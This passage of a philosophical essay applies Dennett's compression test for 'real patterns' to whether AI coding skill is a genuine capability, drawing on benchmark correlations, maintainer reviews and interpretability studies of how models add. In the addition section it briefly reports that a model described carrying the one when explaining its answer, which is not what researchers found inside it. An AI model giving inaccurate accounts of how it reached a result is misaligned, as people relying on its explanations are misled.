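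Before we can count bits, somebody has to turn a system into data, and a sufficiently generous interpretation could find almost anything in it. Tyler Millhouse's criterion therefore counts a complex interpretation against a pattern. With a long enough table of translations, we could read a chess game into the hum of a refrigerator, but this reading fails his test because the table would have to contain the whole game. In a comment for the Santa Fe Institute, he compares reading too much into a system to defending a theory by finding reasons to dismiss contrary evidence. His *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021) argues that the practice of data scientists undermines the usual justification for real patterns, which treats a high-level model as a compressed version of the fine detail.

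### If any pattern is real, are they all?

McAllister argues that no repair can work, because there is no way to separate real patterns from unreal ones. His argument has five premises:

1. We can learn which structures the world contains only from patterns in data.
2. A pattern is one part of a sum. Any dataset $E$ is equal to any pattern $A$ of the same length plus a remainder, because we can always define the remainder as $E-A$.
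3. If only some patterns correspond to structures in the world, then something we can detect in the data must distinguish them from the rest.
4. This distinguishing feature can't presuppose which structures exist, and it can't depend on our choices, such as a rule that the noise must stay below 10 percent.
5. Neither projectibility nor short description provides such a feature.

McAllister concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to be real. He thinks this completes Dennett's idea rather than refuting it. In an earlier article, *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010), he had also concluded that the world shows all possible structures.

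Scientists do split the same data in several ways. McAllister's example is the height of the sea surface, which is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, a difference oceanographers explain by the Earth's rotation. The surface is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity is uneven, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of local factors such as tides, currents and wind. Each of these patterns is noise to someone who studies one of the others. Dennett can accept this, since he also allows many real patterns in the same data. The dispute is about arbitrary patterns that nobody has any reason to look for.

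The second premise is true, but stating a pattern takes bits. Suppose bar code gets 1 percent of a frame's dots wrong. We could instead describe the frame with a pattern made by tossing a coin 900 times, plus a remainder that corrects its errors. Stating the tosses takes 900 bits, and because they disagree with the frame at about half the dots, the remainder takes about 900 more. The total is about 1,800 bits, compared with 123 for bar code and its remainder. Both descriptions reproduce the frame, but only the one using bar code is shorter than the bit map, which takes 900 bits.

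McAllister also gives a reason to think that every pattern is real. He infers that because the world causes the whole of a dataset, it must cause every part into which we can divide the dataset. This doesn't follow. Suppose a tide gauge reads 7 metres and we write the reading as 3 plus 4. If we picked the 3 without looking at the gauge, a different sea level would have changed only the 4. Likewise, our coin tosses would have been the same if the frame had been different, so they are no evidence about the frame.

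He is right that noise often contains something worth finding. Astronomers studying starlight ignored the lines that atmospheric ozone left in their records, and Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to study ozone levels during the twentieth century. But the lines were regular enough to support conclusions about the atmosphere. The example shows that a remainder can contain further real patterns, as Brown claimed about Jones's noise, but not that every way of dividing up the remainder yields one.

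McAllister's objection to projectibility is that no pattern can ever be completely absent from new data, only present with more noise. Calling a pattern non-projectible therefore means that its noise has passed some limit, and he thinks any limit would be arbitrary. But one limit doesn't depend on our choice. When we apply bar code to new frames, it saves bits if fewer than half the dots are wrong, and at exactly half it predicts no better than a coin toss. An error rate just below half may be luck, but in 900 new dots luck would almost never bring it down to 40 percent. McAllister also imagines a dataset of all observations ever made in science. He is right that it can't matter there which patterns we found first and which predictions we checked later, but we could still count bits in such a dataset.

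McAllister's objection to short description is harder to answer. Suppose that a structure causes one pattern in an experiment's data, and that a second pattern, which nothing causes, describes the data less well. We could repeat the experiment with different background causes, chosen so that the noise favours the second pattern. That pattern would then give the shorter description, even though the structure still causes the first one. He concludes that short description is an unreliable guide to what is real.

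But if the second pattern now makes the description much shorter, something causes it. There are fewer than $2^{881}$ messages of 880 bits or fewer, so they can describe fewer than one in 500,000 of the $2^{900}$ possible frames. Even a 20-bit saving would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance, and here the experimenter arranged the background to produce it.

The rest of the objection is correct. The original structure is still acting, and its pattern may no longer shorten the description. A defender of real patterns has to accept this, as Dennett does when he denies that the bar code is still there in frame F. We can use the criterion to identify which patterns some data contain, but not to identify all the causes behind them. On Suñé and Martínez's definition, the first pattern is still real because it was indispensable in the first experiment. But a definition that requires only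 one dataset is easy to satisfy. They note that anybody could make a random string real by writing it twice and calling the result a dataset. They therefore require datasets to come from actual research, but leave open exactly what this means.

Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks that critics who invent perverse patterns expect too much of the definition, which isn't supposed to rule particular examples in or out. That may be enough for a metaphysician, but someone who wants to know whether a particular pattern is real needs a definition that rules some examples out.

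A better reply is to say where a pattern is supposed to hold. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman treats the reality of patterns as relative to a domain and a scale. The gas laws describe a gas with three quantities, although its particles have around $10^{23}$ independent ways to vary. But Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume, holds only approximately and only if the volume changes slowly, and a few particles in a huge space don't behave like a gas. So it is no objection to a pattern that it shortens the description of only some data, as long as we say which data we mean. In McAllister's case, the second pattern is real in the second experiment but not in the first.

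This may seem to let our choices decide what is real, which Ladyman's fourth premise forbids. He answers with a definition from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a particle if it is small enough for the purposes of the investigation. We choose the purposes, but we can't choose whether a description works for them, and classical mechanics, for example, is useless for electrons whatever our purpose.

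Ladyman also expects real things to show up in more than one kind of data. Henri Poincaré accepted atoms when very different experiments gave matching counts of them. An arbitrary pattern is unlikely to pass this test by luck, but plenty of real patterns may fail it too. Ladyman notes, for example, that gliders in the Game of Life appear in only one kind of data.

When we measure the length of a claim about a domain, we have to include the bits needed to describe the domain. Otherwise, we could make every pattern real by choosing its domain freely. In a frame of coin tosses, for example, about half the dots match bar code, and the claim that bar code holds for those dots has no exceptions. But it takes about 900 bits to specify which dots they are.

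## Whether coding skill is a pattern in test results

To apply Dennett's criterion to coding skill, suppose that 50 models each attempt the same 40 coding tasks (the figures are invented). The bit map of their passes and failures takes 2,000 bits, one for each attempt.

We can shorten the description by ordering the tasks from easiest to hardest and giving each model a level from 0 to 40. A model at level 25 should pass the 25 easiest tasks and fail the other 15. Real models sometimes fail an easy task or pass a hard one, so we also list the exceptions, which we suppose are 10 percent of the entries.

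- There are $40!$ possible orders of the tasks, so stating the right one takes $\log_2 40!$, or 159 bits.
- Each model has one of 41 levels, so stating all the levels takes $50\times\log_2 41$, or 268 bits.
- The exceptions take $2{,}000\times H(0.1)$, or 938 bits, by the same formula as for bar code.

The total is 1,365 bits, which is 635 fewer than the bit map. (Saying how many exceptions there are would take another 11 bits or so, which we can ignore.)

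The ladder is a rough version of the Rasch model, but it treats exceptions as equally likely everywhere. Under the Rasch model, exceptions are more common on tasks close to an AI model's level. If real exceptions cluster in this way, a code that allows for the clustering would be even shorter.

With only ten models, the same ladder saves nothing. The levels take 54 bits and the exceptions 188, but the order of the tasks still takes 159. That is about 400 bits in total, no fewer than listing the table's 400 entries directly. Each added model saves about 16 bits, so it takes ten to offset the 159 bits for the order. An evaluator who already knows the order from an earlier test doesn't have to encode it again, and can save bits with a single new model, but only if the same tasks are also hard for that model.

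### Rival descriptions of the same table

The simplest alternative to the ladder records each model's pass rate but not which tasks it passed. The pass rates take 268 bits, the same as the ladder's levels. Because exceptions occur in both directions, pass rates run from 10 percent for a model at the bottom of the ladder to 90 percent for one at the top. If the models are spread evenly between these, the entries take another 1,668 bits, for a total of about 1,936.

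The pass rates save only 64 bits, compared with 635 for the ladder, yet evaluators mostly report pass rates. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that an average score treats every question as equally informative about a model's capability, an assumption that evaluators seldom state. The assumption is false in our table, because we can infer from a pass on a hard task that the model probably passed the easier ones too.

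Coding might also consist of several skills. Suppose we split the tasks into two groups of 20, such as writing new programs and repairing old ones, and give each model a level in each group. Assigning the tasks to groups and ordering each group takes 159 bits, the same as ordering all 40. But we now have to state a hundred levels, which takes 171 bits more than before. A description with two ladders is therefore shorter than a description with one only if the share of exceptions falls from 10 percent to below about 7.5 percent.

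Jo and Wilson also describe statistical models in which a test taker either has a skill or lacks it. To solve $3+4-1$, for example, a test taker needs both addition and subtraction. With five such skills, we would need five bits for each AI model, to record which skills it has, and five for each task, to record which it requires. That makes 450 bits, compared with 427 for the ladder's order and levels. So a checklist of five skills would give a shorter description overall if it left slightly fewer exceptions than the ladder, about 9.6 percent.

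### Coding skill or general ability

The strongest rival explanation is general ability. A model that is good at coding may simply be good at everything, in which case we would learn nothing new from its level on the coding ladder that we didn't already know from tests of mathematics or reading.

If we know each model's general level from other tests, we can use it to predict the coding results and save the 268 bits needed for the coding levels. This produces more exceptions, because some models will be better or worse at coding than their general level suggests. Dropping the coding levels saves bits overall only if the share of exceptions stays below a limit of just under 15 percent. By Suñé and Martínez's criterion, coding levels would be dispensable if they added nothing to the general ones, but a practical evaluator might drop them as soon as they take more bits than they save.

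We can also keep the general levels and add an adjustment for each model, stating whether it is better at coding than its general level, worse, or about the same. These adjustments take 79 bits in total. The table shows what might happen if they reduced exceptions from 13 percent, with general levels alone, to 11 percent.

| Description | Share of exceptions | Bits to state it | Bits for the entries | Total |
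|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit map | – | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Pass rates only | – | 268 | 1,668 | 1,936 |
| Ladder with coding levels | 10% | 427 | 938 | 1,365 |
| Ladder with general levels | 13% | 159 | 1,115 | 1,274 |
| Ladder with general levels and coding adjustments | 11% | 238 | 1,000 | 1,238 |

With these figures, the best description mentions both general ability and coding. The result also depends on the number of tasks. With 200 tasks, separate coding levels would take 383 bits but would help describe 10,000 entries, so they would be worth including if general levels alone left more than about 11 percent of entries as exceptions. A short test can therefore make coding look like nothing more than general ability, even if a longer test would show a difference.

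Psychologists look for the same difference with correlations. Bean and colleagues explain that a test's results should correlate with those of tests for similar phenomena (convergent validity) and only with those (discriminant validity). The word "only" is too strict for overlapping abilities. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defines a capability by its place in a network of expected relations to tasks and other capabilities. He starts from a theory of human abilities that puts a general factor above capabilities such as reasoning, so he expects them all to correlate. By analogy, coding could correlate with every other capability and still be separate if coding tests correlate with one another more than general ability explains.

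### How closely coding tests agree

Scores on real coding tests correlate with one another only slightly more than with scores on other tests. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, from the AI research institute Epoch AI, compares 15 benchmarks sorted by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

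The gap points towards separate skills, but the 0.79 is for all four categories together rather than for coding. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common, and with five models, swapping two neighbours in one of the rankings lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9. The median over many pairs is steadier than any single pair, but a difference of 0.11 is still weak evidence for a separate skill.

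The correlations may also be high because the models compared were released years apart. Epoch AI notes that such models will rank in the same order on almost any test. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The newer model scores higher on everything, which raises the correlation between coding and mathematics whether or not the two have anything in common. Comparing models of similar age and size would be more informative.

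Larger collections of scores show the same dominance of general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis, which looks for a few latent variables behind many correlated scores, to 156 models and ten benchmarks. A single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark is strongly related to it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90 percent of the variance in five benchmarks, including the coding test HumanEval, although only 19 models had complete scores. The same study reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. This is unreliable evidence that coding is separate, because the study accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common.

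If coding were a distinct pattern across models, we might expect coding tests to stand out after removing general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns that remain after this step. It first finds a general component that explains about half the variance in scores. Two coding benchmarks, Aider polyglot and SWE-bench Verified, have weights of 0.29 and 0.23 in this component, compared with 0.30 for a science test and 0.28 for a mathematics test, so coding doesn't stand apart here. A second component is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at multi-step computer tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

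The Epoch post offers two explanations for the general component. We may live in a "deep" world, where a single underlying ability improves performance on everything, or a "contingent" world, where there are many unrelated abilities and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The post says that benchmark scores look much the same in both. The author takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding with tools and its models have not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

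In either world, general ability would be a real pattern in today's scores because it shortens their description. But it would be less projectible in the contingent world. If a developer decided to work on coding alone, its next model could get much better at coding without improving at anything else, and descriptions based on general levels would start to fail.

Tests that divide coding into parts give some support to the view that it is several skills. *DevBench* (2026) compares nine models in six programming languages. Success at using APIs, the interfaces through which programs call other software, had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with success on tasks that require understanding a piece of code's purpose. Success on those tasks had a correlation of 0.74 with success at continuing a pattern in code. However, the 54 combinations of model and language come from only nine models, so they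 aren't independent, and some of the differences may be between languages.

*COMPASS* (2025) scores the same code separately for correctness, efficiency and quality. It finds that correct programs also tend to run efficiently, but that neither correctness nor efficiency is closely related to code quality. These relationships vary in strength between models. The correlation between correctness and code quality was 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.36 for Claude Opus 4. A scale based on whether programs pass their tests would therefore leave out most of what makes code pleasant to maintain.

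### Predicting results that the description hasn't seen

A harder test than correlation is to estimate each model's capabilities from some tasks and use the estimates to predict its results on others. Kearns (2026) did this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The data were the models' scores on 19 kinds of reasoning task from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

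Kearns held back one kind of task at a time and estimated five capability numbers for each model from the other 18. To connect these numbers with the missing task, Kearns used the 80 percent of models that did worst on it. The prediction was then for the best 20 percent, so it had to extend beyond the range of scores used to fit it. Three descriptions competed:

- Kearns's own "structured capabilities", latent variables that depend partly on a model's size and allow for measurement error in each task. The average squared error was 1.156.
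- Principal components, which summarise the scores in a few weighted sums and make no allowance for errors peculiar to one task. The error was 1.473.
- The model's size alone, measured by its number of parameters. The error was 3.561.

Size alone did worst on all 19 tasks. Defenders of real patterns need this kind of result, because it shows descriptions in terms of capabilities beating a simpler rival on held-out results. But it gives no reason to prefer one description of the capabilities over another. The difference between Kearns's method and principal components was not statistically significant ($p=0.637$), and about 70 percent of it came from a single kind of task, working out when something could have happened.

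The study also shows how much the number of capabilities can depend on the analyst's choices. With the original scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation shared by the tasks. After Kearns stretched out differences near the top and bottom of the scale, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 percent. Kearns presents the loss of the dominant factor as an advantage of including model size, but the two largest factors were almost the same when the analysis used the stretched scores and left size out. The change of scale therefore seems to explain most of the loss.

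None of the 19 tasks requires writing a program. The task closest to coding is to identify the shape that some drawing instructions would produce. Kearns's results support the claim that capabilities can predict held-out scores, but we can only infer by analogy that coding skill would predict them too.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared general ability with narrower abilities more directly. They tested how well different latent variables predicted held-out answers from over 4,000 models on all six of the same leaderboard's benchmarks. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. One general factor scored 0.90. Separate factors for each benchmark scored 0.95, with or without a general factor added.

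A factor for each benchmark therefore captured something that general ability alone did not. That something may not have been a skill, because questions in one benchmark share a format as well as a subject. When the factors for the six benchmarks could also correlate with one another, the AUC fell to 0.73, which suggests that the extra flexibility mostly fitted noise. None of the six benchmarks tests code writing, so the study doesn't show whether coding would warrant a factor of its own.

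An older experiment suggests how to find out. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) trained 100 versions of a model to judge whether product reviews were favourable. The versions did about equally well on the products they had learned from but differed on ten other kinds of product. For five of the ten, performance on reviews that required a particular capability, such as handling negation, helped to explain the differences, whereas performance on random subsets of the reviews gave no similar improvement. Yang and colleagues measured how well a formula fitted the existing results, with a penalty for extra terms, and did not test whether it predicted new ones. But a similar comparison with random subsets would show whether sorting coding tasks by skill predicts results any better than sorting them at random.

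### Training on one coding test

We can learn more by changing a model than by comparing models that differ in hundreds of ways. If there is one coding skill, training that improves it on some coding tasks should help on others too. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Django, a software project that supplies 46 percent of the 500 checked repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

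Shibaev and colleagues made three new kinds of task from Django's code. The model either writes a missing method (a named block of code) from a description of what it should do, completes the second half of a method, or finds and repairs a broken one. They also used 341 self-contained programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. They tested seven public models that other developers had trained on records of SWE-bench-style repairs. That training brought little or no improvement on the Django tasks or on LiveCodeBench, though if it had improved a general skill, it should have helped with other work on the same project. Models that Shibaev and colleagues trained on one of their own Django tasks didn't improve on the other Django tasks either.

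Rankings also frequently changed from one coding test to another. Some changes of rank can be due to chance rather than separate skills. Shibaev and colleagues had 359 Django test items, and if two models each have a 50 percent chance on every item, their scores will often differ by three or four percentage points by luck. Close rivals can therefore swap places even if coding is a single skill, but a single skill wouldn't explain why a model ranks several places higher on one kind of coding task than on another.

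The training results also have limits. The models had learned to work through a harness that lets them search files and run commands. The Django tests gave them no such harness, so the tests may not have measured some of what they learned. The models were also fairly small open ones, and their training was narrow. Shibaev and colleagues accept that the big developers' general-purpose models have improved at many kinds of coding at once.

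That combination makes sense if we separate differences between models from changes within one model, as Borsboom and colleagues do for people. Across many models, a single coding level may describe the results well because developers who invest in one kind of coding usually invest in the others. Within one model, training can still change performance on one kind of task without changing it on the others. Shibaev and colleagues define general coding capability as a latent factor that explains why models' results on diverse programming tasks correlate positively, which is a claim about differences between models.

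On this evidence, general ability is the best short description of how models differ, and coding adds at most a modest amount to it. Coding itself seems more likely to be several narrower skills than one. But none of these studies compares how well general ability, one coding skill and several coding skills predict held-out coding results for the same models. Until one does, the case for a single distinct coding skill is weaker than the way developers talk about it suggests.

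### From passing tests to working software

People who pay for a coding model mostly want software that works, so it matters whether the pattern extends beyond tests. One way to find out is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept a model's work. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

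For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these, so their decisions are noisy. METR adjusted for this by counting 68 percent as a full score. Even so, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the benchmark's automatic grader, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the grader. Some rejected patches were badly written, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't solve the problem.

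A lower score from maintainers is compatible with a single coding skill. We could treat maintainers' acceptance as a harder test of the same skill, and the grader's results would still predict which models do better. The reasons for rejection fit a single skill less well, because GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models at code quality in particular. METR also found that maintainers' approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this evidence was weak, and weaker still when METR considered only the models that were the best at release.

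METR doesn't conclude that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied developers who suddenly lost access to a better model. In June 2026 a US export control directive made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs. Hua followed 297 of these developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and combine code, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests, or proposed changes, that were merged into the project within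 a week.

With Fable 5 available, this share was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also examined five occasions when developers moved to a newer model. The share changed by −0.9 points on average, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Neither result is distinguishable from no change.

These results don't show that the benchmark difference was meaningless. In the weeks before the upgrades, 94.5 percent of these developers' pull requests were already merged within a week, so there was little room to improve. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged their own changes 95 percent of the time, usually without anyone else's approval. On our ladder, a merge within a week would be one of the lowest rungs. Almost every model reaches it, so we can't use it to tell strong models from weaker ones. Developers with access to Fable 5 also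 didn't necessarily use it for everything. After it came back, only 27 percent of their pull requests named it.

The gains shrink further from the test. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI coding tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work unattended, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and produced 30 percent more releases (finished versions for others to use). The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not increase.

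Demirer and colleagues compare developers with and without the tools, not models with higher and lower scores, so these figures don't test whether benchmark scores predict useful software. They also attribute the shrinking gains to the people who still have to review changes and launch products. Even a model that never made a programming mistake would add few releases if reviewers couldn't keep up with it, so a small rise in releases is poor evidence that a model lacks coding skill.

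## How a capability can be real without being an internal part

Suppose someone ran the missing comparison and found that one coding level per model predicts held-out coding results better than any rival description. A component realist still wouldn't accept that the models have coding skill until she knew which part or state inside each model the skill corresponds to.

The best argument for her demand starts from the fact that the predictions succeed. It applies to AI capabilities a view that Dennett attributes to Fodor, who held it about beliefs:

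1. When we attribute the capability to a model, we can reliably predict its results.
2. Reliable prediction isn't luck, so something must explain it.
3. The best explanation is a structure inside the model with the same shape as the pattern, whose effects are blurred only by errors from other sources.
4. So if the model has no such structure, the pattern is only apparent.

Dennett accepts the first two steps. The third describes how he made frames A to F, by adding noise to a perfect bar code. As Dennett reads him, Fodor explains our success in predicting people the same way. A hidden process contains the pattern in pure form, and errors in performance and observation partly obscure it. The corresponding claim about coding would be that a model contains a sound programming procedure and fails only when something interferes, such as a misread instruction.

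The component realist's conclusion doesn't follow even if such a structure is usually the best explanation of successful predictions. If researchers searched a model thoroughly and found no such structure, the predictions would still succeed, and we would have to look for another explanation. Her conclusion requires that no other explanation be possible. Dennett suspects that Fodor may believe this, but a single counterexample would refute it.

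### Squares that no step draws

Dennett's second set of frames is meant to be a counterexample. In these frames, majority votes among three dots at a time turn scattered dots into squares. Three dots picked at random from a column that is 70 percent black will have a black majority about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for a column that is 30 percent black. Each vote therefore tends to push a column further towards its majority colour. After many votes, most columns are nearly all black or nearly all white, and edges appear where the share of black dots originally crossed one half.

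The programmer chose the five centres around which the black dots were scattered, so a component realist could say that these centres are an inner structure with the right number of squares in the right places. But the program contains no edges, and a bar code needs edges. The frames show that a process can produce a pattern without containing a copy of it, though not that order can come from nothing.

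Dennett thinks that the order in human behaviour could likewise come from "very many concrete minutiae" that together approximate an ideal. He quotes the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, who valued Aristotle's account of practical reasoning as a description of an order in what people do when they act intentionally, but thought it would be absurd as a description of their actual mental processes. Dennett attributes this order to selection. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics because evolution favoured wings that worked, even though the principles aren't written inside the wings.

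Training an AI model resembles selection in that it acts on results. The training program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make good outputs more likely, however the model produces them. We should therefore expect training to make a model's results more orderly, but we can't assume that it will put the source of that order in one place, though it might if that were the easiest way to get good results.

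Some of the order in behaviour may also come from how we record it. Dennett and Churchland suggest that beliefs look definite partly because people express them in separate words, while the underlying state of the brain varies along many dimensions. Automatic graders may simplify code in a similar way. A program that fails one check out of a hundred and a program that doesn't run can both count as failures, so a table of passes and failures looks more orderly than the programs it records.

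### The queen that came out early

Dennett had already made this point with a chess program in "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977), his review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of one chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because anyone playing the rival could expect to chase its queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program amounted to a statement that the queen should come out early.

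Such a habit could arise in a program that prefers positions in which its pieces attack many squares, and that looks only two moves ahead. The queen can attack more squares than any other piece, so the program will tend to move it into the open. It won't look far enough ahead to find that knights and pawns will harass the queen there. Neither the preference nor the short search is specific to queens.

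Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory requires thoughts to be explicit in the mind, but the rules that lead from one thought to another can be implicit in how the mind works. The chess program does explicitly represent the positions it considers, and its tendency to move its queen early is a feature of how it handles them. This is a reasonable defence of his theory of belief, but it doesn't help the component realist about AI capabilities. Coding skill is more like the program's tendency than like a particular thought, so it is hard to see why it would need an internal part of its own.

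### Whether the pattern causes anything

A component realist could accept that the pattern exists but deny that it causes anything. If the weights cause a model's behaviour, coding skill may just be a by-product. Dennett replies to this sort of worry in a footnote about causal powers. He defines a causal power as a difference in the world that makes a further difference, and says we can test for one by manipulating variables.

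His definition requires more than prediction. A barometer, for example, predicts a storm without causing it. Scores on two coding tests may correlate because both depend on a common skill, or only because the richest developers work on everything. Either way, one score predicts the other equally well until somebody intervenes. Shibaev and colleagues intervened by training models on single kinds of Django task. Their results count against a single coding skill as the cause, though not decisively, because the training was so narrow.

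When a manipulation succeeds, we can speak of a cause without first finding a part. A traffic jam consists only of cars, but it can make you late, and it can last for hours while every car in it is replaced. You would still have been late if the police had removed any one car, but not if they had cleared the jam. Similarly, retraining a model from a different random starting point might produce very different weights but the same skill. If users then got the same results, the skill would explain those results better than either set of weights would.

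### How language models add

Addition is a good test case for finding an inner structure that matches a capability, because we know exactly what the pattern is. Suppose a model adds every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 and gets 95 percent of the million sums right (the figures are invented). Each answer is one of 1,999 possible numbers and takes about 11 bits, so a bit map recording every answer takes about 11 million bits. We could instead describe the model as giving the correct sum and list the exceptions, using about 286,000 bits to identify the wrong answers and another 550,000 to record them. This description is less than a tenth as long as the bit map, so the model's ability to add is a real pattern in these results, however the model produces them.

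In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that several open language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. A component realist might have expected the procedure that children learn at school, which adds column by column and carries the one. A small share of the models' neurons accounted for most of their arithmetic performance. One neuron might respond when a number in the problem falls within a certain range, and make some of the possible answers more likely. No single rule gives the sum, but many of them together usually favour the right answer. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to a given problem reduced accuracy more than switching off other neurons.

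Researchers later found more organisation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the model estimates the sum, while another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 has the right last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which isn't what the researchers found inside it.

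Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose a more unified mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, which records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles, such as the cycle of last digits. They argue that the models add by combining rotations, much like moving a clock hand forward. If they are right, some rules of thumb that looked separate may be parts of one procedure.

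These studies cover small or older models that answer in one step, and a newer model that writes out its working or uses a calculator may add quite differently. Even for the models studied, researchers haven't settled how far addition depends on one procedure or on many. But we could tell that the models could add without settling this. Coding involves far more than addition, so we have even less reason to insist on finding a single procedure for it before we call it a real capability.

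### An exchange about grammar

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* has published a debate on real patterns in language models, although it concerns grammar rather than capabilities in general. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) ask what the models' success means for the structures that linguists describe, such as the subject of a sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, always assigned the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one when the subject was plural, and did so 79 percent of the time when it was singular. People get the verb right in such sentences 85 percent of the time.

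Futrell and Mahowald also describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on simple English in which every verb was next to its subject. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the same sentence with "are". The pattern therefore held in sentences unlike any in their training data, which is good evidence that it is projectible.

Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a grammatical structure is real if it allows simple prediction, compression and causal modelling, even if a more detailed theory can do without it. They don't think anybody has to find the mechanism first, because it may be irreducibly complex, but they do want researchers to look for it. They imagine finding one neuron that is positive exactly when a word stands in a certain grammatical relation to another, though they say no real experiment would give such a clean result. If researchers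 found no sign of the relation, they might have used the wrong method, the model might do without the relation, or both the model and people might do without it. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a structure is missing.

In their commentary *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman (2026) suggest that Futrell and Mahowald's account may be the wrong way round. Futrell and Mahowald put the messy network at the bottom and the neat grammar on top. In the Game of Life, the underlying rule is simple, and complicated things like gliders and eaters appear at a higher level. If the analogy holds, grammar could instead be the deeper description, like Life's rule. Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether the patterns are in the language that people produce or in their cognition.

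In their April 2026 reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better analogy than the Game of Life, because beliefs are easy to state but what goes on in the brain is complicated. They borrow Dennett's example of the belief that the moon is not made of cheese, which we hold even if we have never thought about it. They think that probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, yet talking about beliefs helps us predict what people do.

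This reply answers the objection about direction, because Dennett's criterion compares descriptions of data, whether or not the underlying law is simple. Even in Conway's Game of Life, where the rule is very short, a description in terms of chess moves is much shorter than one that lists every cell. But the reply doesn't settle where the patterns are, because Futrell and Mahowald say only that linguistic reality is messy in brains, in models and as an abstract system. The question is easier to answer for an AI capability, where the pattern is in the results of a particular model on a stated range of tasks in a stated harness.

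Millière (2026), in *Keeping it real*, agrees that grammar is a real pattern but thinks we can say more, because many statistical regularities are real patterns too. He wants to know which algorithm a model follows, meaning the steps that take it from input to output. To find out, researchers can give the model one sentence about "the keys" and another about "the key". They then copy the internal state that seems to record singular or plural from the second run into the first. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", and similar swaps work in many sentences, they have evidence that it follows an algorithm that uses this information.

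Any network could count as following any algorithm if the translation between the network's internal states and the algorithm's steps were complicated enough. Millière therefore suggests allowing only fairly simple translations, and requiring the algorithm to predict what happens with new swaps and unfamiliar sentences. These requirements closely resemble those for a real pattern in behaviour, and he regards algorithms as a special class of real patterns. He doesn't require a separate part for each skill, since very different arrangements of neurons can carry out the same algorithm.

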